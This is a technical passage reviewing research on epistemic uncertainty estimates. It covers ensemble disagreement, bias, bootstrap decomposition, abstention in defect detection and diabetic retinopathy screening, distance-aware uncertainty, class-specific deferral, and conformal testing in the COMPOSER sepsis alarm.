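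In the drug example, every well-trained member predicts 50% for the child. To represent the missing knowledge, half of them would have to predict 10% and half 90%, but training penalises both answers because 50% is the better forecast on the available evidence. Young tested this by training ensembles of eight small networks on a problem with these probabilities. As the amount of training grew 3,000-fold, their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005, while the true uncertainty from missing knowledge stayed at 0.53 bits.

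Recalibration cannot fix this, because 50% is already the correct forecast. A system that abstains when total entropy is high would still withhold its answer, since the entropy is still 1 bit, but its operator would not learn that treating one child could resolve much of the uncertainty.

An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, and Young's other theorem is closer to that practice. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, labels without noise, and training by gradient descent until the model fits every example. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples span, so the members' predictions at a new input differ only because of their starting weights in the other directions.

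Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can depend on how their weights were initialized. Suppose each member predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the only training example has inputs $(1,0)$ and label 3. Every member learns $w_1=3$, but $w_2$ keeps its random initial value, which has standard deviation $\alpha$. For the input $(1,2)$ the members predict $3+2w_2$, so their predictions have a standard deviation of $2\alpha$. With the same data, this is 0.2 if the engineer chose $\alpha=0.1$ and 2 if $\alpha=1$.

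In general, let $P_Nx$ be the part of an input $x$ that lies in directions the training examples do not cover. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, then

$$\text{ensemble variance}=\alpha^2\|P_Nx\|^2,\qquad \text{true epistemic variance}=\tau^2\|P_Nx\|^2.$$

The ensemble's variance differs from the true variance by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. They matched the true variance only when $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

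Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure and not missing knowledge. This seems too strong for the linear theorem, because both variances contain $\|P_Nx\|^2$, which measures how far $x$ extends in directions the training data did not cover. Since $\alpha$ is fixed within one ensemble, disagreement ranks inputs in the same order as true epistemic variance, and only its scale is wrong. For example, the input $(5,0)$ correctly scores zero and $(1,2)$ correctly scores higher. This argument relies on a linear model and a prior that is the same in all directions, so it may not carry over to deep networks, which Young expects to fall between the two theorems.

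### When every member makes the same mistake

Ensemble members can also agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call current estimates of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally incomplete", partly because they leave out this shared error. A model's expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many retrained models, and variance is the spread around that average. Disagreement can reflect only the variance, even though bias also comes from what the model has failed to learn.

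The example has one input, $x$, between 0 and 1. The true curve is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, and each observation adds noise with a standard deviation of $x^2$. Where $x$ is below 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves with very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve is simple but the noise is large. A good method would therefore show high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and high aleatoric uncertainty above it.

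Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten networks, each predicting both the curve and the size of the noise. On the left, regularisation (training techniques that favour simpler functions) kept the networks from learning the waves. The networks made similar errors there, so the ensemble's epistemic estimate was low and its noise estimate was high.

At $x=0.1$, for instance, the true curve is at −0.93 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If every member predicts 0, each can fit the data only by treating the gap as noise, so it learns a variance of about $0.93^2+0.01^2\approx0.86$. The estimated standard deviation of the noise is then about 93 times too large, while the epistemic estimate is zero. An operator who trusted this split would conclude that more data could not help, even though the networks need more data from that region.

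Heiss and colleagues reply to such objections that the inconsistency vanishes when models are expressive enough. This answers only part of the objection. Jiménez and colleagues agree that large networks can represent nearly any curve, but regularisation and limited data still bias what the networks learn. The reply is weakest when data are scarce, because a flexible model then needs more regularisation to avoid fitting noise.

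They also object that the members of a deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so disagreement among them cannot show how a prediction would change with a different sample of data. To measure that change, they generated 20 datasets from the same curve and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble and every other method they tried underestimated the spread across all 200 networks. They advise users in safety-critical work to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately on held-out data. The advice is sensible but has exceptions, since the linear theorem shows that large starting weights can push disagreement above the true value.

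### The case for ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, accept that ensembles measure only the randomness of training, but argue that this randomness makes up most of epistemic uncertainty in practice.

They first prove that, with enough data, mutual information depends on the variance of the predicted probability. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the approximation is

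$$I \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2p(1-p)\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

The formula works well even for the hospital that recorded 2 complications in 4 patients. The variance there is 1/28, so the formula gives 0.103 bits, compared with an exact value of 0.110.

One can estimate such a variance with the *bootstrap*, which imitates the collection of new data by reweighting the existing examples at random and retraining. Jain and Bates prove that a bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the true value as the dataset grows. They then split it into two parts. Let $p_{D,s}$ be the prediction of a network trained on reweighted dataset $D$ with random seed $s$, $\bar p_D$ its average over seeds and $\bar p$ its average over everything:

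$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_D[H(\bar p_D)]}_{\text{data sampling}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p_D)-\mathbb{E}_s[H(p_{D,s})]\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

Suppose two networks trained on one version of the data predict 90% and 50%, and two trained on another version predict 70% and 30%. The two versions average 70% and 50%, which are fairly close, so data sampling contributes only 0.03 bits to the disagreement. Networks trained on the same version differ more, so training randomness contributes 0.13 bits.

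Jain and Bates made this comparison on four classification tasks. They created up to 25 reweighted versions of each dataset and trained as many networks on each version. Training randomness accounted for the larger part of the disagreement every time.

| Task | Training examples | Data sampling, as a multiple of training randomness | Ensemble disagreement, as a multiple of training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
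| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Uncertainty estimates from ordinary ensembles also ranked test cases in nearly the same order as the part of uncertainty caused by randomness in training, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that this explains why ensembles work. They add that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data.

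That last suggestion is risky for rare cases. Averaging more members reduces random variation in the prediction but cannot add information missing from the data. Data sampling also mattered most on the smallest dataset, where it made up roughly 40% of the total. The skin-lesion networks used features from a pretrained model, so dataset size may not be the only reason. When Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its images, the multiple rose from 0.11 to 0.21 and the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.79. The ensemble still captured the larger part, but less accurately.

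A deeper problem is that the proof may not cover what ensembles measure. It assumes that the data determine essentially one best set of parameters, so retraining from a new random start would change very little. The experiments instead found that training randomness had a substantial effect. Jain and Bates acknowledge that this assumption is doubtful for deep networks and that their guarantee weakens when data are scarce. The bootstrap also fails in Young's example, because reweighting adult records cannot reveal anything about children.

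### Graph networks whose members agree

Most of the evidence for ensembles comes from images. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested them on graph neural networks, which handle linked items such as road segments or the atoms in a molecule. Each prediction draws on information from neighbouring items.

The clearest failure was in estimating traffic speeds between measured points on a road network. A five-member ensemble predicted speeds better than a baseline that gave every road the same average and spread. But the ensemble's uncertainty was so low that it scored far worse than the baseline on negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the measured points, scored 0.98.

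On six other datasets, the ensembles beat the baseline but improved only slightly on a single network. They raised the probability assigned to the correct answers by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. The networks in an ensemble agreed even when their errors grew. When Vieira and colleagues tested one regression model on a differently connected part of its graph, the share of variation it explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet the ensemble's gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

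Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement to smoothing. All members fit the measured points, so they agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one neighbour to the next, the members cannot differ much in between. Their theorem limits the total variance across the graph based on how much the predictions may vary between neighbours beyond what the labels require, and how well the unmeasured points connect to measured ones. On a single road with measured points at both ends, the same amount of extra variation allows a total variance about 20 times larger with nine unmeasured points between them than with one. Larger gaps in the data therefore allow more disagreement, but the members may still agree if the network smooths strongly.

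The ensemble members had different weights. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that different weights had produced nearly the same predictions. Checking that the weights differ therefore does not prove that the ensemble is usefully diverse.

Disagreement between models can also respond weakly to changed inputs outside graph data. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied world models, networks that predict how an environment will change. The spread of a three-member ensemble rose by only 13% after a change in the scene's appearance and by 24% to 28% after a switch to a different history. The members were trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, so the absolute spread may differ in a fully trained ensemble.

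### What an operator can infer from the signal

Low disagreement among a model's members cannot by itself show that the model had enough data. The members may agree because the data were sufficient to determine the answer, but also because training led them to the same hedged prediction, because they share a bias, or because the network smooths out their differences. Measured disagreement can be the same in all these cases. Showing that there was enough data requires other evidence, such as a count of similar training cases or the error rate on held-out cases of the same kind. A hospital with only four patients of a given kind cannot measure that error rate precisely, and should treat the model as untested on such patients however closely its members agree.

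High disagreement is more useful, since it shows that data and training together did not settle the prediction. But the operator cannot learn from it whether to collect more data or different data. Young proposes testing whether epistemic uncertainty falls as ordinary data accumulate, since a significant fall in its true value would prove that such data help. The test gave the right answer in all 20 simulation runs. However, it needs a reliable measurement of epistemic uncertainty, which an ensemble may not provide, and finding no significant fall proves nothing because the fall may just be slow.

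Disagreement between models can still rank cases usefully even if it does not measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained a five-member ensemble to predict air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time, but its members generally disagreed more where errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Widening the intervals by factors of about 2.6 to 3.4, chosen on separate cars, raised their coverage to 95%.

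The ensemble had trained only on fastbacks. Its average disagreement was higher for a random estate car than for a random fastback 88% of the time. For notchbacks, which are closer in shape to fastbacks, it was higher only 56% of the time, little better than chance. On estate cars, the pressure error rose by 35% but disagreement rose by only 11%. Multiplying disagreement by a fixed number can't correct this, because it would raise the estimates for familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same proportion.

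Even for ranking, disagreement alone may be the wrong measure. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated reviewers who could check 10% of a classifier's decisions, and compared ordering the review queue by disagreement with ordering it by the total entropy of the averaged prediction. Across 40 settings, the share of the classifier's errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with the disagreement queue.

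For example, if three ensemble members predict 99%, 90% and 80%, their disagreement is 0.06 bits and the total entropy is 0.48 bits. If they predict 55%, 50% and 45%, the disagreement is only 0.005 bits but the entropy is 1 bit. Ranking the cases by disagreement puts the first one higher, although the ensemble is much more likely to be wrong about the second.

Adding more members to the ensemble did not help. In the settings where scatter differed most between ordinary and shifted cases, the shortfall grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with 50. Bernardino and Aparicio prove a related result for a slightly different classifier. A larger ensemble makes it easier to recognise the kind of input on which members scatter widely, but averaging also cancels more of that scatter, so the scatter has less effect on whether the final answer is wrong.

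The cases were simulated, and in many settings much of the error came from ambiguity that all members shared, which favours entropy. The simulation also counts errors that enter the queue, whether or not reviewers would correct them. A queue that catches fewer errors could still lead to more corrections if it contains fewer close calls and more cases where the reviewer knows something the model never learned. Bernardino and Aparicio leave that question to a study with real reviewers.

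## Inspection and screening for faults and disease stages that were rare or absent in training

In inspection and screening, the most harmful errors often involve the class with the fewest training examples. A factory that works properly makes few defective parts, so its records may hold thousands of good items for every faulty one, and no examples of a new kind of fault. Eye clinics photograph far more healthy retinas than badly damaged ones. With abstention, such a system can become more accurate on average and still miss the rare cases.

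### Holding back a stake

Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, added an extra output to a defect classifier, which they call a reservation. Training then works like betting. The model divides one unit of money between the possible labels and a reserve. It gets back $k$ times what it staked on the correct label, keeps the reserve and loses the rest. It learns to maximise the expected logarithm of what it ends up with:

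$$\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j\log\big(k\,\hat p_j+\hat p_{\text{res}}\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the true probability of label $j$, $\hat p_j$ is the stake on it, $\hat p_{\text{res}}$ is the reserve and $C$ is the number of labels. Butt and colleagues prove that $k$ must lie between 1 and $C$ for the model to have a real choice. Below 1 it does best to hold everything back, and above $C$ it never holds anything back. In their illustrative example, the system answers when its largest stake exceeds the reserve.

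With two labels and $k=1.5$, if the likelier label has probability 90%, the best bet stakes 0.7 on it and keeps 0.3, so the system answers. At 75%, the best stake is 0.25, so the system abstains. The break-even point is 83%, so the ideal version of this method is equivalent to Chow's rule with an error threshold of 17%.

The calculation casts doubt on the claim that the reserve measures epistemic uncertainty. It assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty, yet the model still abstains on close calls. In the illustrative example, too, the rejected points lie along the boundaries between classes. The reserve is another output of the same network, and nothing in the training forces it to be large for an item unlike anything in the training data.

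The main experiment used synthetic data about circuit boards. The classifier used six measurements, such as humidity and solder stencil thickness, to identify an open circuit, a solder bridge or no defect. A higher $k$ makes the model answer more often, so engineers can use it to set coverage. With a target coverage of at least 90%, the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 98.17%, which cut the error rate by 63%. When Butt and colleagues made the classes overlap more, accuracy rose only from 87.59% to 89.94%, which cut the error rate by 19%. They did not vary the number of training examples, so neither result shows how the method performs when training data are scarce.

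The method's real-world test used 266,170 reports about devices already in use, from a US Food and Drug Administration database, and no data from a real production line. The task was to classify each text as describing a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. At the same target coverage, accuracy rose from 94.68% to 97.23%. It came close to 100% when the system answered about 70% of cases.

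Only 1,801 of the reports, or 0.7%, concerned deaths. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it had about 360 such reports. At 90% coverage, the error rate of 2.77% amounts to roughly 1,300 errors, so the system could have misclassified every report of a death and still reached 97.23% accuracy. There is no reason to think it did, but Butt and colleagues give only overall accuracy. They suggest that people or further automated checks could examine the rejected cases, but they did not study that step.

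### Higher accuracy, same missed faults

Suppose a factory inspects 1,000 items, of which 20 are faulty, and its classifier abstains on the 100 items with the lowest confidence.

| | Flagged, all answered | Passed, all answered | Flagged, 100 withheld | Passed, 100 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Good items | 40 | 940 | 6 | 874 |

Accuracy rises from 94.8% to 98.0%, but the same 12 faulty items leave the factory because the 100 items sent to an inspector are all good. This happens when the missed faults resemble good items, so the classifier passes them with high confidence and abstains only on false alarms and odd-looking good parts.

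Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found a similar effect on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy always rose as the models abstained more. The models' accuracy on their worst group sometimes rose slowly, sometimes fluctuated, and in one dataset of celebrity photographs fell throughout. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to ordinary confidence scores.

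Their explanation depends on the margin, which is the model's confidence, with a positive sign when the model is right and a negative sign when it is wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on 69% of that group, and abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy to 82% on the cases it still answers. If the mean is −0.5, the model is right on 31%, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 18%. Abstention removes the cases in the middle of the curve, so accuracy on the rest depends on the relative size of the two tails.

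One of the five tasks was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid and no tube, who matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, abstention helped all the groups. But this training requires group labels, which a factory can't have for a fault it has never seen.

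### Severe eye disease left out of training

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested how well networks classify the most serious stages of a disease when those stages are missing from training. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, and doctors grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The networks had to decide whether an eye had at least moderate disease, the point at which guidelines call for an ophthalmologist. In the severity-shift test, the researchers trained the networks on 33,545 images with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 images of severe or proliferative disease. In the country-shift test, they trained the networks on images from the United States and tested them on noisier images from India, taken with different equipment.

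The benchmark compared a single ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and several kinds of variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each method, Band and colleagues referred the images with the highest total entropy and measured accuracy on the rest.

| Method | Severe eyes: accuracy with 0%, 50% and 70% referred | Indian images: accuracy with 0%, 50% and 70% referred |
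|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.4%, 93.2%, 98.6% | 86.2%, 87.6%, 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4%, 99.5%, 100% | 86.8%, 88.1%, 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of three | 74.5%, 89.8%, 97.0% | 87.5%, 92.4%, 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5%, 86.7%, 94.1% | 84.1%, 92.1%, 92.7% |
| Radial variational inference | 52.0%, 59.3%, 63.9% | 71.8%, 81.5%, 85.9% |

All eyes with severe disease need a doctor, so accuracy on them is the share that the system catches. The ensemble missed a quarter of them when it answered every case. After it referred half, it still missed about one in ten of the rest, or 5% of all eyes with severe disease. Monte Carlo dropout missed almost none after referring half.

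These referral rates overstate how well the methods would work in a clinic, because they cover only severe eyes, and a clinic would rank those alongside all other eyes. A randomly chosen severe eye had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar eye only 35% of the time with Monte Carlo dropout, compared with 44% for the single network and 57% for the ensemble. A clinic that used Monte Carlo dropout to refer its most uncertain fifth of patients would probably refer less than a fifth of the severe cases.

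Much of this confidence was justified. Severe damage is often easier to see than moderate damage, and Monte Carlo dropout classified most of it correctly. A system can also detect unfamiliar cases well and still classify them poorly. An ensemble of radial networks scored severe eyes above familiar ones for unfamiliarity 80% of the time but classified only 54% of the severe eyes correctly. Confident errors are dangerous because a doctor who sees only referred cases would never see them. Band and colleagues found that the single network, mean-field inference and another variational method assigned low uncertainty to many of the severe eyes they misclassified.

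### Patients and cameras from elsewhere

On images from the United States, Monte Carlo dropout was the best single model, and referring half of the images to doctors cut its error rate from 9.1% to 2.6%. On the Indian images, referring half cut its error rate only from 13.2% to 11.9%, so doctors would have read half the images for little benefit. Referring 70% of the Indian images left the single network with a higher error rate on the remaining images than referring none. Mean-field inference had been among the weaker methods on the US images, but referring half of the Indian images cut its error rate from 15.9% to 7.9%.

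An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. AUC, a standard measure for screening, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. When the methods answered all cases, every one had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones. Monte Carlo dropout scored 91.4% on the American images and 94.0% on the Indian ones, but only 65.3% on the Indian images that remained after 70% had been referred. A hospital that wants to rely on referral therefore has to test referral itself on its own patients. Even a small local sample can help. When Band and colleagues used some Indian images to choose the networks' training settings, but not to train them, both accuracy and referral improved.

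A much larger successor shows that the choice of method still depends on the disease. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used more than 242,000 retinal photographs from 32 datasets, covering retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. One method classified 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. With this method and a general-purpose network, the system could answer 61% of glaucoma cases at an error rate of 5%, against 44% with plain confidence. For retinopathy, the method ranked errors less well than plain confidence did, and no method could answer more than 6% of cases at that error rate, which would leave at least 94% to a person.

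The spread of predictions in a five-member ensemble was worse than plain confidence at ranking errors for all nine combinations of disease and model. This is limited evidence against ensembles, because Jebeli and colleagues trained only the final layer of each member on top of one frozen network, so all the members relied on the same image features. Freezing the network probably also explains part of the poor retinopathy result, since the classifiers were less accurate than the best of Band and colleagues' to begin with.

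### Measuring distance from the training data

An ensemble can fail to notice an unfamiliar eye because its members agree about it. Distance-aware methods instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, show what a cautious model should do with this distance. If $q$ is the probability that an input is of a familiar kind, and anything at all might be true of unfamiliar inputs, the safest forecast is

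$$p(y\mid x)=q\,p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)+(1-q)\,\frac{1}{C}.$$

If a network is 95% sure that an eye is healthy, but there is only a 40% chance that the image is of a familiar kind, its confidence should drop to 68%.

Their system replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the Gaussian process becomes less certain as the features move away from those of the training images. In the simplest case, with $n$ training examples at one point, noise variance 1 and a new input at distance $d$ from them, the variance of the prediction is

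$$1-e^{-d^2}\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

At distance zero, the signal is 0.2 with four examples and 0.0025 with 400, so it is higher when data are scarce, as it should be. At a distance of 1.5, it is about 0.9 in both cases, because even many examples provide little information about an input that is unlike all of them.

Feature-density methods need less computation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) estimates how densely the training examples fill each part of the feature space and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. In the version that *probly* (2026) describes, the software fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses the entropy of the network's ordinary output to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Both scores come from a single run of the network. With very few examples of a fault, however, the estimated shape of that fault's distribution is unreliable.

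All these methods depend on the features, and a network keeps only the features that helped it during training. Suppose images differ in two respects, and only the first helped to predict the training labels. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$ are five units apart, but if the network drops the second number, the distance between their features is zero. A Gaussian process will then assign the unfamiliar $(1,5)$ the same low uncertainty as the familiar $(1,0)$. This is called *feature collapse*, and *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the usual training objective for such models directly encourages it. For example, bleeding into the gel that fills the eye occurs only in advanced retinopathy, so a feature for it would not have helped a network trained on eyes with at most moderate disease.

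Liu and colleagues counter feature collapse with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Combined with shortcuts that carry the input past each layer, this keeps inputs that are far apart from being mapped to the same features. But some unseen cases are close to familiar ones. For example, most signs of severe retinopathy are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease. This closeness is harmless when the familiar cases have the right label for the new one, as they do here because moderate and severe disease both need a doctor. But a part with a hairline crack may be closest to thousands of good parts, and the short distance then supports wrongly labelling it as good.

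It is also unclear how well these scores work near the training data. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) notes that earlier studies had tested them mainly on telling unfamiliar datasets from familiar ones, an easier task than recognising a rare stage of a known disease. The retinopathy benchmark included no distance-aware method, so it doesn't show whether one would have flagged the eyes with severe disease.

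### Deferring by the class at risk

When engineers know in advance which classes are dangerous, they can look for uncertainty about those classes in particular. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into approximate contributions from each class:

$$C_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{2\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over repeated runs of a network and $\operatorname{Var}(p_k)$ is its variance. Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters because a rare class usually gets a low probability, and a low probability has little room to vary. With an average of 6%, about what their network gave the most severe grade, the variance can never exceed 0.056 however much the runs disagree. A variance of 0.002 contributes 0.017 to the total for a class with an average of 6%, but only 0.0017 for a class with an average of 60%.

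They also cut the training examples of one class of clothing image to a tenth and left the other classes unchanged, a control that the experiments with shrinking datasets had lacked. The network's average probability for that class fell from 93% to 73%, while the variance rose by a factor of 2.7 and $C_k$ by a factor of 4.2. This is good evidence that uncertainty can rise when a single class is short of training examples, although the test did not cover a class with none.

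Toure and Stephens trained a network on eyes of every retinopathy grade and tested it on 7,948 images, of which 1,777 showed disease that needed treatment. The network classified 655 of these as safe, a miss rate of 37%. They then used different scores to choose a fifth of all the images to defer. The counts below follow from the rates they report.

| Score used to choose the deferred fifth | Accuracy on the rest | Eyes needing treatment that were deferred | Of these, eyes the network would have missed | Miss rate among those not deferred |
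|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 84.2% | 748 | about 242 | 40% |
| Mutual information | 83.8% | 594 | about 254 | 34% |
| Largest $C_k$ among the dangerous classes | 82.7% | 484 | about 265 | 30% |

Deferring by entropy raised accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, the highest of the three, but it also raised the miss rate among the remaining eyes. Among eyes that needed treatment, the network had missed 37% overall but only 32% of those deferred, so entropy was worse than a random choice at finding the missed ones. Deferral still helped some patients by sending about 242 missed eyes to a doctor, but it also sent about 506 that the network had already correctly classified as diseased.

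Bernardino and Aparicio's simulated reviewers caught more errors with entropy than with disagreement. In the retinopathy results, entropy also does better if every error counts the same, but disagreement does better if the aim is to catch untreated disease. A designer has to decide which errors matter before choosing a signal, and an overall accuracy figure hides that decision.

The class-specific score is not a safe default either. When Toure and Stephens replaced their network with one that used Monte Carlo dropout, the class-specific score barely outperformed mutual information over the whole range of coverage. A different score, based on whether probability moved back and forth between safe and dangerous classes, did far better than both. All these scores require someone to name the dangerous classes beforehand. Sometimes a clinic can catch more disease just by lowering the probability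 at which it calls an eye diseased, though this causes more false alarms. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) compares its uncertainty methods with plain changes of threshold, because a fall in missed cases does not prove that the uncertainty estimates caused it.

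## A sepsis alarm that can answer "indeterminate"

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It can become life-threatening within hours, whereas a retinal photograph can usually wait a few days for a specialist. UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2024) reports that at least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 die. Early antibiotics and fluids improve patients' chances, so many hospitals run software that searches patient records for the first signs. When the software raises too many false alarms, nurses and doctors stop trusting it.

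COMPOSER, a system from the University of California San Diego, is designed to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it, and it updates its prediction every hour. To reduce false alarms, it abstains when a patient's data differ too much from its stored examples, returning the label "indeterminate" instead of a risk score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's three modules.

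### From hospital records to a risk score

The first module deals with old measurements. COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, and at any given hour many of them are out of date. The module multiplies each value by a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$f(\delta,\alpha)=2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^2\delta/24}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement and $\alpha$ is a constant that COMPOSER learns separately for each variable. With $\alpha=1$, the weight is 1 for a fresh result, 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. The values are on a scale where zero means average, so an old result gradually turns into an average one.

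This weighting also discourages the network from predicting sepsis from how often patients are tested instead of from the results. Doctors test sicker patients more often, so a network could learn this shortcut, but it would fail at a hospital with different routines. After the weighting, a small network condenses the data into a list of 40 numbers.

The second module checks whether this list is similar enough to stored lists from earlier patients. If it is, the third module, another small network, turns the list into a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above a fixed threshold raises an alarm.

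### Testing whether a patient is familiar

The second module uses conformal prediction, which judges a new case by its rank among stored ones. COMPOSER stores two equal-sized sets of cases, one septic and one non-septic. Each case is a *window*, which is one patient's data at one hour.

To measure how unusual a window is, COMPOSER adds up its similarity to every other window in the set and reverses the sign. If $h_i$ is the list of numbers for window $i$, its unusualness is

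$$\eta_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}.$$

Each term in the sum is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The *p-value* is the share of stored windows that are at least as unusual as the new one. COMPOSER calculates it once for each set. The new window gets a risk score if either p-value is above 5%, and is otherwise indeterminate.

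Suppose each set holds 100 windows. If only three of the septic windows are as unusual as the new one, the p-value is 3% and the patient does not fit that set. If 40 of the non-septic windows are as unusual, the second p-value is 40% and the patient still gets a score.

The test result depends on a group's share of the stored set, not on how many examples the group contains. Suppose 96 of 100 stored windows are of a common kind, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The other four are of a rare kind, with a similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.2 to the common ones. A new patient of the rare kind closely matches those four, but COMPOSER sums similarity over the whole set, so the patient's total is $96\times0.2+4\times0.95=23$, compared with 86.5 for a common window. Only the four rare stored windows are as unusual, so the p-value is 4% and the patient fails the test for that set.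 The result would be the same with 400 rare windows among 10,000, although 400 examples may be plenty to learn from.

### When there are few stored cases

The usual formula for a conformal p-value also counts the new case itself. With $n$ stored cases it is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{stored cases at least as unusual as the new one}\}}{n+1}.$$

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the added 1 makes the test's guarantee exact. The guarantee is that a 5% threshold rejects at most 5% of ordinary cases, provided the new case and the stored ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that nothing about their order or origin sets any of them apart. With 19 stored cases, for instance, an ordinary new case is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it is the most unusual only one time in 20.

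But $p$ can never fall below $1/(n+1)$. With nine stored cases the minimum is 10%, so a test with a 5% threshold can't reject any new case, however unusual. Rejection first becomes possible with 19 stored cases, and then only if the new case is more unusual than all of them. A hospital with four patients of some rare kind therefore can't use them as a separate stored set to recognise cases that don't belong to that kind.

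The formula Shashikumar and colleagues give for COMPOSER omits the added 1, so its p-value can reach zero. With nine stored cases, the test could then reject a patient, but it would also reject one ordinary patient in ten, twice the intended rate. With 1,000 stored cases the rate would be 5.1%, so the omission matters only for small sets.

Even the exact guarantee is an average over all the stored sets that a hospital might have collected. With 19 stored cases and a 5% threshold, about one hospital in seven would get a set that rejects more than 10% of its ordinary patients. With 999 cases, this would almost never happen. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found a similar problem in simulations that screened many cases at once. Ordinary conformal p-values controlled the share of false discoveries for an individual user only when the stored set was very large.

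An alarm that relies on a small stored set is also less reliable when conditions change. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested alarms for defective products with as few as two stored photographs of good items. With four photographs and a threshold meant to give 20% false alarms, the actual rate on one image collection was 34% after they added noise to the test images. On a second collection the alarms were too cautious instead, so an engineer could not have known in advance which way to correct the threshold.

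Thai and Nguyen also show why a large number of cases may provide less evidence than it seems to. Suppose a detector fails completely on a fraction $\alpha$ of all product types. The chance that a test on $n$ randomly chosen types includes none of them is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Getting this chance below 5% takes 14 types if $\alpha$ is 20%, and 59 if $\alpha$ is 5%. More photographs of the same types don't lower it. The same arithmetic applies to hospitals. Records from two hospital systems, however many patients they cover, provide only two examples of what can happen when software moves to a new system.

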